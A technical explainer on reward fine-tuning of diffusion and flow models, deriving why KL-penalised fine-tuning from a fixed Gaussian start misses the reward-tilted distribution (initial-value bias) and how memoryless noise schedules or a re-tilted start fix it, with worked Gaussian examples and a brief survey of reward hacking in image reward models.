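# Initial-value bias in reward fine-tuning of diffusion models, and memoryless noise schedules

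## What is reward fine-tuning of a diffusion or flow model meant to produce?

Diffusion models and flow models are generative models that start from random noise and turn it, in many small steps, into an image, a video, a sound clip or a molecule. A developer first trains such a model on a large collection of examples, until its samples resemble the collection. Reward fine-tuning is a later round of training. It starts from the finished model, called the base model, and adjusts it so that its samples earn higher scores from a function r(x), the reward, which usually stands in for human taste. A high score is only half of the aim, because the samples should also remain things that the base model could plausibly have made. The tilted distribution expresses both wishes in one formula:

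$$p^*(x) \propto p_{\text{base}}(x)\,\exp(r(x)).$$

Here $p_{\text{base}}$ is the distribution of the base model's samples. Fine-tuning should multiply each image's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, then rescale the probabilities so they add up to one. Whether a training method produces this distribution depends on how the model generates its samples.

### From noise to a sample

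Both kinds of model rest on a recipe for spoiling data. Take a finished example $X_1$, draw $X_0$ independently from a standard Gaussian of the same dimension, and mix the two:

$$X_t = \beta_t X_0 + \alpha_t X_1, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

The weight $\alpha_t$ goes from 0 to 1 and $\beta_t$ from 1 to 0, so t = 0 is pure noise and t = 1 is the finished example. This is the reference path, in the notation of *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the training method of that name. Flow models commonly use the linear case, $\alpha_t = t$ and $\beta_t = 1-t$, in which the mixture moves in a straight line from the noise to the example. The marginals of the path are the distributions $p_t$ of $X_t$ at each single time t.

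The recipe cannot generate anything by itself, since it needs $X_1$ to begin with. A generator has to work from the current point alone. Many noise-example pairs pass through a point x at time t, each on its way somewhere else, and the velocity is their average direction of travel:

$$v(x,t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{d}{dt}X_t \,\middle|\, X_t = x\right],$$

which in the linear case is the average of $X_1 - X_0$ over the pairs that pass through x. A neural network can learn this by plain regression. The trainer draws a pair and a time, forms the mixture, and asks the network for the derivative under a squared-error loss, whose minimiser is the conditional mean. To make a sample, one draws $X_0$ and integrates the ordinary differential equation (ODE) $dX_t = v(X_t,t)\,dt$ from 0 to 1. Single trajectories no longer follow the straight lines, but the population does: at every time the generated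 $X_t$ has distribution $p_t$, and so $X_1$ has the distribution of the data. Albergo, Boffi and Vanden-Eijnden (2023), in *Stochastic Interpolants*, proved this for a broad class of paths, including ones that do not start from Gaussian noise.

Diffusion models usually learn a different quantity. The score, $s(x,t) = \nabla \log p_t(x)$, is the gradient of the log density, and it points towards where noisy data are more common. Because $X_0$ is Gaussian, the score has a simple reading:

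$$s(x,t) = -\frac{1}{\beta_t}\,\mathbb{E}[X_0 \mid X_t = x].$$

The score is the best guess at the noise in x, up to sign and scale, so a network that predicts the noise also gives the score.

Velocity and score carry the same information. Averaging the reference path over all pairs that pass through x gives $x = \beta_t \mathbb{E}[X_0|x] + \alpha_t \mathbb{E}[X_1|x]$, and averaging its time derivative gives $v = \dot\beta_t \mathbb{E}[X_0|x] + \dot\alpha_t \mathbb{E}[X_1|x]$, where a dot means a derivative in time. Eliminate $\mathbb{E}[X_1|x]$ between the two, put in the score for $\mathbb{E}[X_0|x]$, and what remains is

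$$v(x,t) = \kappa_t\, x + \eta_t\, s(x,t), \quad \text{with } \kappa_t = \dot\alpha_t/\alpha_t \text{ and } \eta_t = \kappa_t\,\beta_t^2 - \beta_t\,\dot\beta_t.$$

For the linear path, $\kappa_t = 1/t$ and $\eta_t = (1-t)/t$, so we can compute a flow model's score from its velocity $v$ as $s = (t\,v - x)/(1-t)$, without further training.

### One model, many samplers

With the score in hand, one can inject fresh noise during generation and still get the right samples. The ODE becomes a stochastic differential equation (SDE),

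$$dX_t = \left[v(X_t,t) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(t)^2\, s(X_t,t)\right]dt + \sigma(t)\,dB_t,$$

where $B_t$ is Brownian motion: over a short step of length h, the last term adds a new Gaussian draw of size $\sigma(t)\sqrt{h}$. The function $\sigma(t)$ is the noise schedule, and it can be any non-negative function for which the equation makes sense. The marginals stay at $p_t$ whatever it is.

The check takes one line. The Fokker–Planck equation describes how the density $\rho_t$ of such a process changes, and for this process it reads

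$$\partial_t \rho_t = -\nabla\cdot(v\,\rho_t) - \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\,\nabla\cdot(s\,\rho_t) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\,\Delta\rho_t.$$

If $\rho_t = p_t$, the last two terms cancel because $s\,p_t = \nabla p_t$, which leaves the equation for the ODE. The fresh noise spreads the density out, and the score term pulls it back by exactly as much. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) includes a formal proposition with the same argument. The terms would not cancel without the factor of one half on $\sigma^2$, which Domingo-Enrich's lecture slides *Reward fine-tuning for flow and diffusion models* (2024) omit in one formula.

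The choice of $\sigma$ does affect how the finished sample $X_1$ depends on the starting noise $X_0$. The marginal distribution of $X_1$ determines how often each sample appears over many runs, but not how samples are paired with starting noise. At $\sigma = 0$, $X_0$ fully determines $X_1$, so a second run from the same $X_0$ gives the same image. With $\sigma > 0$, $X_1$ also depends on the noise added along the way, so two runs from the same $X_0$ diverge. Albergo and colleagues stress that the ODE and the SDEs are different stochastic processes that share only their marginal distribution at each time.

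A one-dimensional example shows the size of the effect. If the data are standard Gaussian and the path is linear, then $p_t$ is Gaussian with mean zero and variance $D_t = t^2 + (1-t)^2$, the score is $-x/D_t$, and the velocity is $(2t-1)x/D_t$. The ODE multiplies the starting point by $\sqrt{D_t}$, which returns to 1 at $t = 1$, so $X_1 = X_0$. With a constant noise schedule $\sigma$, the SDE is still linear, and the correlation between $X_0$ and $X_1$ is $\exp(-\pi\sigma^2/4)$. That is 0.97 at $\sigma = 0.2$, 0.46 at $\sigma = 1$ and 0.04 at $\sigma = 2$. In every case $X_1$ is standard Gaussian, so someone who saw only the finished samples could not tell the schedules apart.

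The well-known samplers are members of this family. In *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, Song, Meng and Ermon (2020) started from the earlier denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM), which adds fresh noise at every step. They observed that its training loss depends only on how noisy each example is at each time, not on how the noise at different times is related along a path. The same trained network therefore works for a range of samplers that add different amounts of fresh noise, including DDPM. They called the sampler that adds none DDIM. Later authors often use "DDIM" for the whole range, with $\sigma = 0$ as the usual setting.

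Their update rule runs in discrete steps and with time reversed. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues converted it to continuous time and found that it matches the SDE above to first order in the step size. The path is curved, with $\alpha_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ and $\beta_t = \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$, where $\bar\alpha_t$ increases from 0 to 1.

| Sampler | $\alpha_t$ | $\beta_t$ | $\eta_t$ | $\sigma(t)$ |
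|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-matching ODE, linear path | $t$ | $1-t$ | $(1-t)/t$ | 0 |
| DDIM, usual form | $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ | $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ | $\dot{\bar\alpha}_t/(2\bar\alpha_t)$ | 0 |
| DDPM | $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ | $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ | $\dot{\bar\alpha}_t/(2\bar\alpha_t)$ | $\sqrt{\dot{\bar\alpha}_t/\bar\alpha_t}$ |

The link between starting noise and final image also appears in image generation experiments. Song and colleagues found that DDIM, unlike DDPM, produces images with the same high-level features when run from one starting noise with different numbers of steps, and that blending two starting noises gives a sensible blend of the two images.

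The ODE and the SDEs produce exactly the same distributions only with a perfect network and infinitely small steps. Albergo and colleagues point out that with an approximate score the distributions differ somewhat. The theory of reward fine-tuning generally ignores this difference by assuming that the base model is perfectly trained. Practitioners still routinely use the freedom to choose $\sigma$. *Flow-GRPO* (2025), a reinforcement-learning method for flow models, converts the ODE into an SDE with the same marginals because its training rule needs a probability for each step, and a deterministic step does not have a useful one.

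### The reward, and what it should do to the distribution

A reward model takes a finished sample, usually together with the text prompt, and returns a number. (The prompt stays fixed, so the formulas below leave it out.) Several popular reward models for images, surveyed in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026), are neural networks trained on people's choices between pictures. HPSv2 and PickScore adapt CLIP, a network that relates images to text, and ImageReward builds on a similar network called BLIP. Others use an object detector to check whether the things in the prompt are in the picture. A reward can also have nothing to do with taste. If r(x) is the log probability of some observation o given x, the tilted distribution is proportional to $p_{\text{base}}(x)\,p(o|x)$, so by Bayes' rule fine-tuning amounts to conditioning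 the model on o. *A unified perspective on fine-tuning and sampling with diffusion and flow models* (Domingo-Enrich, Du and Albergo, 2026) also covers a problem from physics, sampling from a density known only through an energy function. There the base is a Gaussian, and the reward is the target's log density minus the Gaussian's, up to a constant.

The exponential in the formula comes from a particular way of trading reward against closeness to the base. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q,

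$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right],$$

is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It grows large when p often produces things that q almost never does. Suppose one may choose any distribution p over finished samples, and wants a high expected reward minus the divergence from the base. With $Z = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[\exp(r)]$, assumed finite, and $p^* = p_{\text{base}}\exp(r)/Z$,

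$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_p[r] - \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}) &= \mathbb{E}_p\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{base}}(x)\,\exp(r(x))}{p(x)}\right] \\
&= \mathbb{E}_p\left[\log\frac{Z\,p^*(x)}{p(x)}\right] \\
&= \log Z - \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*).
\end{aligned}$$

The first term does not depend on p, and the second is best at zero, so the tilted distribution is the only optimum. Many papers weight the KL term. For example, *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (Anil, Haque and colleagues, 2025) uses a coefficient that ends up dividing the reward inside the exponential. Dividing r by that coefficient beforehand gives the formula above, so we can leave the coefficient out without losing generality.

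Suppose a base model makes a dull picture nine times in ten and a striking one the tenth time, and the rewards are 0 for the dull picture and log 9, about 2.2, for the striking one. The tilt multiplies the striking picture's weight by nine, which makes the two equally likely. Pictures with equal rewards keep their relative odds, and a picture the base model never produces stays at probability zero, however high its reward. If the reward has an upper limit $r_{\max}$, one can sample exactly from the target without any fine-tuning, though wastefully, by drawing from the base model and keeping each x with probability $\exp(r(x) - r_{\max})$.

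### Why keep the base model in the objective?

Without the KL term, the best p would put all its weight on whatever scores highest, and for a learned reward that is often not a good picture. Reward models are neural networks that score some images wrongly, and training against one pushes the generator toward images whose scores are too high. This is called reward hacking, and it raises the score while lowering the quality the score should measure. To test reward models for such errors, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of generated images, one clean and one with a visible defect according to human judges, and checked which image each model scored higher. HPS scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs, barely more than half. ImageReward did so in 133, and a widely used aesthetic score in only 84, fewer than half.

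They also trained an image model, Janus-Pro, against several of these rewards. The HPS run drifted to over-saturated colours, and duplicated limbs and merged objects appeared under every reward. Janus-Pro generates images token by token, like a language model, so these runs are only indirect evidence about diffusion. But diffusion models are tuned with the same reward models, and the pattern recurs. In *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026), tuning a diffusion model on HPS v2.1 raised that score but worsened other scores and the look of the images. In *GARDO* (2025), rewarding a flow model for legible text, as judged by text-recognition software, raised the reward but lowered image quality.

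The KL term is the usual defence, and it penalises moving to images that the base model would hardly ever produce. *GARDO* lists slower learning and less exploration of new, high-reward images as drawbacks. The KL term also does not correct a bad reward, since a defect that the base model sometimes produces will become more common if the reward model scores it highly. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues observed in 2024 that most fine-tuning methods for diffusion models, unlike those for language models, had largely ignored the base distribution.

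### The divergence that trainers can compute

One reason for that contrast is that the KL term in the derivation is hard to compute for a diffusion model. The term compares distributions of finished samples, so evaluating it requires the probability that the fine-tuned model assigns to a given $X_1$. A language model gives this probability directly, as a product of its token probabilities. A diffusion model can reach the same image along countless trajectories, and the probability of the image is an integral over all of them. Anil and colleagues call the endpoint KL intractable. That is a little strong for the noiseless sampler, since Albergo and colleagues list an exact and computable likelihood formula among the advantages of ODEs. But the formula requires an extra integral along the trajectory of every sample, and a trainer would have to differentiate through it at every update.

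The KL divergence is far easier to estimate over whole trajectories. With $\sigma > 0$, each short step of the sampler is a Gaussian draw with a known mean and variance. Fine-tuning shifts the mean but not the variance, so the KL divergence for one step is the squared shift divided by twice the variance. Summing this along sampled trajectories estimates the KL divergence between the two models' entire generation processes, and takes very little computation beyond running both networks. Trainers who want a KL penalty commonly use this one.

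It is a different quantity from the one in the derivation. By the chain rule for KL divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{trajectories}) = \mathrm{KL}(\text{finished samples}) + \text{average KL}(\text{trajectories, given the finished sample}).$$

The last term is never negative, so the trajectory penalty is an upper bound on the endpoint penalty, and a model with a small trajectory penalty is close to its base. However, replacing the endpoint penalty with the trajectory penalty generally changes the optimum when the starting noise is held to its original Gaussian distribution.

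## Why does fine-tuning with a KL penalty miss the tilted distribution?

When the starting noise keeps its Gaussian distribution, fine-tuning with a KL penalty on trajectories reweights images by reward separately for each starting noise. Among the images the model can reach from the same noise, probability shifts toward those with higher reward. It can't shift from one noise to another, because each noise still starts the same share of runs. The tilted distribution reweights images by reward alone, whatever noise they came from, so the two results generally differ.

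### Two starting noises

Suppose a sampler starts from noise A or noise B with equal probability and produces either a good image or a bad one. The base model produces a good image with probability 0.9 from A and 0.1 from B, so half of its images are good. A good image has reward ln 9 and a bad one has reward 0. The tilted distribution multiplies the weight of good images by nine, which raises their share to 4.5/(4.5 + 0.5) = 0.9.

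Now fine-tune the sampler with a KL penalty on everything that happens after the starting noise. Since A and B keep their probabilities, the objective splits into one problem for A and another for B. Each is a problem we have already solved, expected reward minus the KL divergence from a base distribution, and the best answer is to tilt that base distribution:

$$\text{from A: } \frac{0.9\times 9}{0.9\times 9+0.1}\approx 0.988, \qquad \text{from B: } \frac{0.1\times 9}{0.1\times 9+0.9}=0.5.$$

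The average is 0.744, well below 0.9. Nearly all images from A were already good, so there was little room for the reward to improve them. Images from B improved a lot, but few were good to begin with, and half of all runs still start from B.

The shortfall depends on how strongly the starting noise determines whether the image is good. If A always led to a good image and B never did, the target would still be 0.9, but fine-tuning would leave the share of good images at 0.5. Every image from A would already be good, and giving B any chance of a good image would make the KL divergence infinite. If both noises led to a good image half the time, fine-tuning would raise the share to 0.9 for each, which matches the target.

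### Fine-tuning as a control problem

Real samplers have a continuum of starting noises, with a long random trajectory after each. The general argument uses stochastic optimal control, the theory of steering a random process at the lowest cost. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues write the fine-tuned sampler as the base sampler plus a correction,

$$dX_t = \left[b(X_t,t) + \sigma(t)\,u(X_t,t)\right]dt + \sigma(t)\,dB_t, \qquad X_0\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I),$$

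where $b = v + \tfrac12\sigma^2 s$ is the base model's drift and $u$ is the control, the part that fine-tuning learns. The task is to choose $u$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\int_0^1 \tfrac12\,\|u(X_t,t)\|^2\,dt - r(X_1)\right].$$

The first term is the control cost. It looks like a plain penalty on large corrections, but it is also the KL penalty on trajectories. In a step of length h, the control shifts the mean by $h\sigma u$ and the variance is $h\sigma^2$ in each coordinate, so the squared shift over twice the variance is

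$$\frac{\|h\,\sigma u\|^2}{2h\sigma^2} = \frac{h}{2}\,\|u\|^2.$$

As the steps shrink, the sum of these terms becomes the integral in the objective. *Stochastic Control for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models* (Han, Razaviyayn and Xu, 2024) does the same calculation for the DDPM sampler with its finite steps.

Girsanov's theorem gives the continuous-time result directly. It compares how likely a given trajectory is under the fine-tuned process $P^u$ and under the base process:

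$$\log\frac{dP^u}{dP_{\text{base}}}(X\,|\,X_0) = \int_0^1 u\cdot dB_t + \int_0^1\tfrac12\|u\|^2\,dt.$$

Here $B_t$ is the Brownian motion that drives the fine-tuned process. Averaged over fine-tuned trajectories, the first integral is zero, because each new increment of $B_t$ has mean zero whatever the control did before it. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}_{X_0}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(P^u(X|X_0)\,\big\|\,P_{\text{base}}(X|X_0)\big)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\int_0^1\tfrac12\|u\|^2\,dt\right].$$

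*Fine-tuning of diffusion models via stochastic control* (Tang, 2024) proves a version that also allows the starting distribution to change, and states the conditions under which it holds. Roughly, the control must not be so large that the averages are no longer well defined. The control problem is therefore to maximize expected reward minus the path KL, which is the KL divergence between distributions over trajectories that start from the same noise.

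The correction enters as $\sigma u$, so changing the drift by $\delta$ adds $\|\delta\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$ to the KL penalty per unit of time. The same change is therefore penalized more when the sampler adds less noise. At $\sigma=0$ the control drops out of the equation, and Domingo-Enrich and colleagues point out that fine-tuning then has no effect. This is the continuous counterpart of the example in which A and B fully determine the image.

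### The best trajectories from one starting noise

Fix the starting noise at $x_0$ and, for a moment, allow any distribution $P$ over trajectories that begin there. The algebra that produced the tilted distribution works again, with trajectories in place of finished samples:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[r(X_1)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(P\,\big\|\,P_{\text{base}}(\cdot|x_0)\big) = \log Z(x_0) - \mathrm{KL}\big(P\,\big\|\,P^*(\cdot|x_0)\big),$$

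$$P^*(X|x_0) = \frac{P_{\text{base}}(X|x_0)\,\exp(r(X_1))}{Z(x_0)}, \qquad Z(x_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[\exp(r(X_1))\,|\,X_0=x_0\right].$$

The optimum is $P^*$, the base model's trajectories reweighted by the exponentiated reward of the sample they end in. (Continuous trajectories have no densities in the strict sense, but they do have ratios of densities, and the argument needs only the ratios.)

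The lowest achievable cost from $x_0$ is therefore $-\log Z(x_0)$. Control theorists call the lowest expected future cost from a state the value function, $V(x,t)$. Starting the same argument at time t instead of time 0 gives

$$V(x,t) = -\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[\exp(r(X_1))\,|\,X_t=x\right],$$

so the normalising constant for a starting noise is $Z(x_0)=\exp(-V(x_0,0))$. A low $V$ marks a state from which the base model tends to reach high rewards. In the example, the constant is $0.9\times9+0.1=8.2$ for A and $0.1\times9+0.9=1.8$ for B.

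We still have to check that some control produces $P^*$, since a control can only shift the drift. Reweighting trajectories by $\exp(r(X_1))$ multiplies the probability of a short step from x to y by $\exp(V(x,t)-V(y,t+h))$. For a short step this is close to $\exp(-\nabla V\cdot(y-x))$, up to a constant. Multiplying a Gaussian by the exponential of a linear function moves its mean by the variance times the slope and leaves the variance alone. The mean therefore moves by $-h\sigma^2\nabla V$. The control moves it by $h\sigma u$, and equating the two gives

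$$u^*(x,t) = -\sigma(t)\,\nabla V(x,t).$$

At t = 1 the value function is $-r$, so the best correction follows the gradient of the reward. Earlier in generation, the best correction points towards states from which the base model would probably go on to reach a high reward, and this direction can differ from the reward gradient. For this reason, Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024) warn against adding the reward gradient to the drift at every step in *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control*.

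### The factor that does not integrate out

To get the distribution over all runs, multiply $P^*(X|X_0)$ by the Gaussian density of $X_0$ and keep only the two ends of each trajectory:

$$p^*(X_0,X_1) = p_{\text{base}}(X_0,X_1)\,\exp\big(r(X_1)+V(X_0,0)\big).$$

Without the term $V(X_0,0)$, integrating over $X_0$ would give the tilted distribution, up to a constant. But any optimum with a fixed initial distribution needs such a term to keep that distribution unchanged. If we integrate over $X_1$ instead, the average of $\exp(r(X_1))$ given $X_0$ cancels $\exp(V(X_0,0))$ exactly, which leaves $X_0$ with its original Gaussian distribution.

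Integrating over $X_0$ gives the distribution of finished samples:

$$p^*(X_1) = p_{\text{base}}(X_1)\,\exp(r(X_1))\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[\exp(V(X_0,0))\,|\,X_1\right].$$

The last factor averages $1/Z(X_0)$ over the starting noises from which the base model could have made $X_1$. If the finished sample carried no information about its starting noise, this factor would be a constant and would vanish when we rescale, but in general the sample does carry some. An image that mostly comes from noises that tend to lead to high rewards, where $Z(X_0)$ is large, has a small factor, so it gains less probability than its reward would justify. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call this error "initial value function bias", shortened here to initial-value bias.

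In the example, a good image came from A with probability 0.9 and from B with probability 0.1, so its factor is 0.9/8.2 + 0.1/1.8 ≈ 0.165. For a bad image, the factor is 0.1/8.2 + 0.9/1.8 ≈ 0.512. The reward should raise the odds of a good image from 1:1 to 9:1, but these factors reduce the odds to about 2.9:1, which gives the same share of 0.744 as before.

Better training cannot fix this, because the optimum itself is biased. Han and colleagues, for example, prove that their algorithm converges to the optimal control for a path-KL objective with a Gaussian start. When that objective has a biased optimum, the algorithm converges to the biased distribution.

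### Why path KL and endpoint KL disagree

The same error can also be explained through the penalty. Path KL exceeds endpoint KL by the average divergence between the fine-tuned and base models' distributions over trajectories that end in the same finished sample, so the two are equal only if fine-tuning leaves those distributions unchanged. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) states that the fine-tuned process may change which finished samples occur but must preserve the base model's conditional noising process, which is the distribution of the earlier, noisier states given the finished sample.

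That condition, together with the tilted distribution at the end, fixes everything else. One would draw $X_1$ from the tilted distribution and then draw a trajectory that the base model might have followed to reach it. The probability of a trajectory is then $P_{\text{base}}(X)\exp(r(X_1))/Z$, with a single constant $Z=\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[\exp(r(X_1))]$ for all starting noises. Uehara and colleagues show that this process has the distribution

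$$\frac{p_t(x)\,\exp(-V(x,t))}{Z}$$

at every time t. At t = 1 it is the tilted distribution. At t = 0 it is

$$\nu^*(x_0) = \frac{p_0(x_0)\,\exp(-V(x_0,0))}{Z},$$

where $p_0$ is the original Gaussian density. The starting noise needs a tilt of its own, in favour of noises from which the base model tends to do well. A fixed Gaussian start rules that out unless $V(x_0,0)$ is the same for every noise.

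The control itself needs no change. Tang shows that the joint problem separates: one can find the best control from each starting point, and then choose the best distribution of starting points given the results. The formula for $u^*$ does not involve the starting distribution. The same fine-tuned network therefore gives the tilted distribution when its runs begin from $\nu^*$ and the biased one when they begin from the Gaussian. The example shows both:

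| | Noise A | Noise B | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good images, base model | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Average of exp(r), base model | 8.2 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Good images after fine-tuning | 0.988 | 0.5 | |
| Share of runs, fixed start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.744 good |
| Share of runs, re-tilted start | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.9 good |

A model with a fixed start could still produce 90% good images, but the path penalty is too large for that to be the optimum. With equal shares of A and B, the smallest path KL that reaches 90% is 0.73, which requires raising the probability of a good image to about 0.997 from A and 0.803 from B. The endpoint KL between a 90% share and the original 50% share is only 0.37. Moving from a share of 0.744 to 0.9 would add 0.34 to the expected reward and 0.44 to the path KL, so the optimum stays at 0.744.

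The comparison with $\nu^*$ also limits how bad the bias can be. The biased process and the ideal one use the same control and differ only in where they start, so the KL divergence between their trajectories is $\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,\nu^*)$. Looking only at finished samples discards information and can never increase a KL divergence, a fact known as the data-processing inequality. Therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{biased samples}\,\|\,\text{tilted distribution}) \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,\nu^*) = \log Z + \mathbb{E}_{p_0}[V(X_0,0)].$$

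Tang uses the same inequality to bound the error from an inexact starting distribution. The bound is loose in the example, where the left side is 0.10 and the right side is 0.26. The bound is small when the rewards the base model is likely to reach vary little from one starting noise to another.

### Why language models do not have this problem

Developers fine-tune language models with an objective of the same form, reward minus a KL penalty summed over generation steps, and its optimum is the tilted distribution. A language model's steps are the tokens of the finished text, so the text determines the whole trajectory. Once the text is known, no divergence remains, so path KL equals endpoint KL. There is also no starting noise to hold fixed, and training can change even the first token's probabilities.

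A language model's prompt is comparable to a diffusion model's starting noise. Training usually averages the objective over a set of prompts that the model cannot alter, and the optimum tilts the answers to each prompt separately, with a separate normalising constant for each. The formula is the one for $P^*(X|x_0)$ with the prompt in place of the noise. This is the right behaviour for prompts, since a developer wants better answers to the questions people ask, not a shift towards questions that are easier to answer well. Path-KL fine-tuning with a fixed start treats the noise in a diffusion model like a prompt. But users of an image model do not care which noise an image came from, so they gain nothing from keeping each noise's share of the output fixed.

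Domingo-Enrich and colleagues suggest that the bias is probably why KL penalties, which are common for language models, have seen little use with diffusion models. This is a conjecture about other researchers' motives. A KL penalty also slows learning, which could have deterred researchers even if they knew nothing about the bias.

### Who found the bias

Uehara and colleagues came first, in February 2024. Their objective optimises the drift and the starting distribution together, and they prove that the optimal process starts from the re-tilted noise $\nu^*$ and ends with tilted samples. They also prove that this optimum preserves bridges, the distributions of trajectories given the finished sample, which is the condition for path KL to equal endpoint KL. They describe learning the starting distribution as critical to reaching the target, and they train an additional model to do it. Their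 experiments on proteins, DNA and images don't test that claim, because none of the baselines they list differs from their method only in the starting distribution.

Tang followed in March 2024 with a rigorous treatment of the same joint problem. As printed, the objective of Uehara and colleagues gives the penalty on the starting distribution half the weight that their result requires, while Tang's version gives it the full weight. Tang's proof already contains the law of the optimal trajectories from a single starting noise, with its normalising constant, and the formula for the bias follows from this law in one step.

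In September 2024, Domingo-Enrich and colleagues derived the extra factor $\exp(V(X_0,0))$ for the Gaussian starting distribution that practitioners use, and named the problem. They credit Uehara and colleagues with observing it earlier. Their own remedy keeps this starting distribution and chooses the noise schedule so that $X_1$ is independent of $X_0$, a property they call memoryless.

*Are we really tilting?* (2026) confirms the error by deriving it in closed form for Gaussian data. With any schedule that is not memoryless, the optimal control moves the mean less than the exact tilt would and leaves the distribution wider, in every direction.

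## How large is the bias?

The bias can range from negligible to total, depending on how strongly the starting noise affects the finished sample and how far the reward should shift the distribution. For Gaussian data, both effects have simple formulas. For image models, there is little published evidence, and it does not separate the bias from other effects of the noise schedule.

### A Gaussian example

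The worked examples here are this reference's own calculations. Take again one-dimensional data with distribution N(0,1) and the linear path, for which $X_t$ has variance $D_t = t^2 + (1-t)^2$. The sampler is

$$dX_t = \frac{2t-1-\tfrac12\sigma(t)^2}{D_t}\,X_t\,dt + \sigma(t)\,dB_t.$$

The fresh noise has mean zero, so the average of $X_1$ over many runs from the same $X_0$ follows the drift alone:

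$$\mathbb{E}[X_1\,|\,X_0] = X_0\,\exp\left(\int_0^1\frac{2t-1}{D_t}\,dt - \int_0^1\frac{\sigma(t)^2}{2D_t}\,dt\right).$$

The first integral is zero, because $2t-1$ is half the derivative of $D_t$ and $D_t$ equals 1 at both ends. Since $X_0$ and $X_1$ both have variance 1, the factor that multiplies $X_0$ is their correlation:

$$\rho = \exp\left(-\int_0^1\frac{\sigma(t)^2}{2D_t}\,dt\right).$$

For constant $\sigma$, we use $\int_0^1 dt/D_t = \pi/2$ to get the earlier formula, $\rho = \exp(-\pi\sigma^2/4)$. Under the memoryless schedule, $\sigma(t)^2 = 2(1-t)/t$, the integral $\int_0^1 \sigma(t)^2/D_t\,dt$ diverges at $t = 0$, so $\rho$ is zero.

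From a starting noise $x_0$, the base model produces samples with distribution $N(\rho x_0,\,1-\rho^2)$. Fine-tuning tilts this distribution separately for each $x_0$. With the reward $r(x) = cx$, the tilt adds c times the variance to the mean, so the samples from $x_0$ become $N(\rho x_0 + c(1-\rho^2),\,1-\rho^2)$. Averaging over the Gaussian starting noise gives

$$X_1 \sim N\big(c(1-\rho^2),\,1\big), \qquad\text{while the target is } N(c,1).$$

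Fine-tuning achieves a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of the intended shift $c$. Starting from the ideal, re-tilted distribution $\nu^*=N(c\rho,1)$ would supply the remaining $c\rho^2$, because the sampler carries a fraction $\rho$ of the initial shift $c\rho$ through to its output.

The reward $r(x) = -x^2/2$ asks for a narrower distribution instead. Its target is N(0, 0.5), in agreement with the general formula for Gaussian data and quadratic rewards in *How to Guide Your Flow* (2026). Tilting from each $x_0$ and then averaging gives a variance of

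$$\frac{1+(1-\rho^2)^2}{(2-\rho^2)^2},$$

which is about 0.556 when $\rho^2 = 0.5$.

| Noise schedule | Correlation $\rho$ | Share of the shift achieved, $r = cx$ | Variance, $r = -x^2/2$ (target 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma = 0$ | 1 | 0% | 1 |
| $\sigma = 0.2$ | 0.97 | 6% | 0.892 |
| $\sigma = 0.5$ | 0.82 | 32% | 0.630 |
| $\sigma = 1$ | 0.46 | 79% | 0.507 |
| $\sigma = 2$ | 0.04 | 99.8% | 0.500 |
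| Memoryless | 0 | 100% | 0.500 |

Fine-tuning misses the same fraction of the shift for every c, so the absolute error grows with c. At $\sigma = 1$ and c = 1, the mean is 0.79 instead of 1, which would be hard to notice in a handful of samples. At c = 10, it is 7.9 instead of 10, an error of about two standard deviations. The KL divergence from the fine-tuned distribution to the target is $c^2\rho^4/2$, which is 0.02 for c = 1 and 2.2 for c = 10.

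For a linear reward, the bias has exactly the same effect as a reward weight that is too small. Moving the mean by $m$ requires an endpoint KL of $m^2/2$, but a path KL of at least $m^2/(2(1-\rho^2))$. A trainer who knew $\rho$ could reach the target by multiplying the reward by $1/(1-\rho^2)$, which is about 1.26 at $\sigma = 1$ and 3.1 at $\sigma = 0.5$.

### Uneven data and separate modes

That correction relies on having only one direction to correct. If the data have standard deviation $\tau$ instead of 1, the same derivation gives

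$$\rho = \exp\left(-\frac{\pi\sigma^2}{4\tau}\right),$$

so the sample keeps more memory of the starting noise in directions where the data are more spread out. At $\sigma = 1$, fine-tuning achieves 41% of the intended shift in a direction with $\tau = 3$ and 99.5% in one with $\tau = 0.3$. Raising the reward weight until the first direction is right pushes the second about 2.4 times too far. Natural images vary more in their coarse structure than in their fine texture. If the Gaussian result carries over, a constant schedule would hold back changes in composition more than changes in texture.

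For a quadratic reward, *Are we really tilting?* finds that the variance in each direction equals the tilted value when there is no memory and rises steadily towards the base model's value as memory becomes complete.

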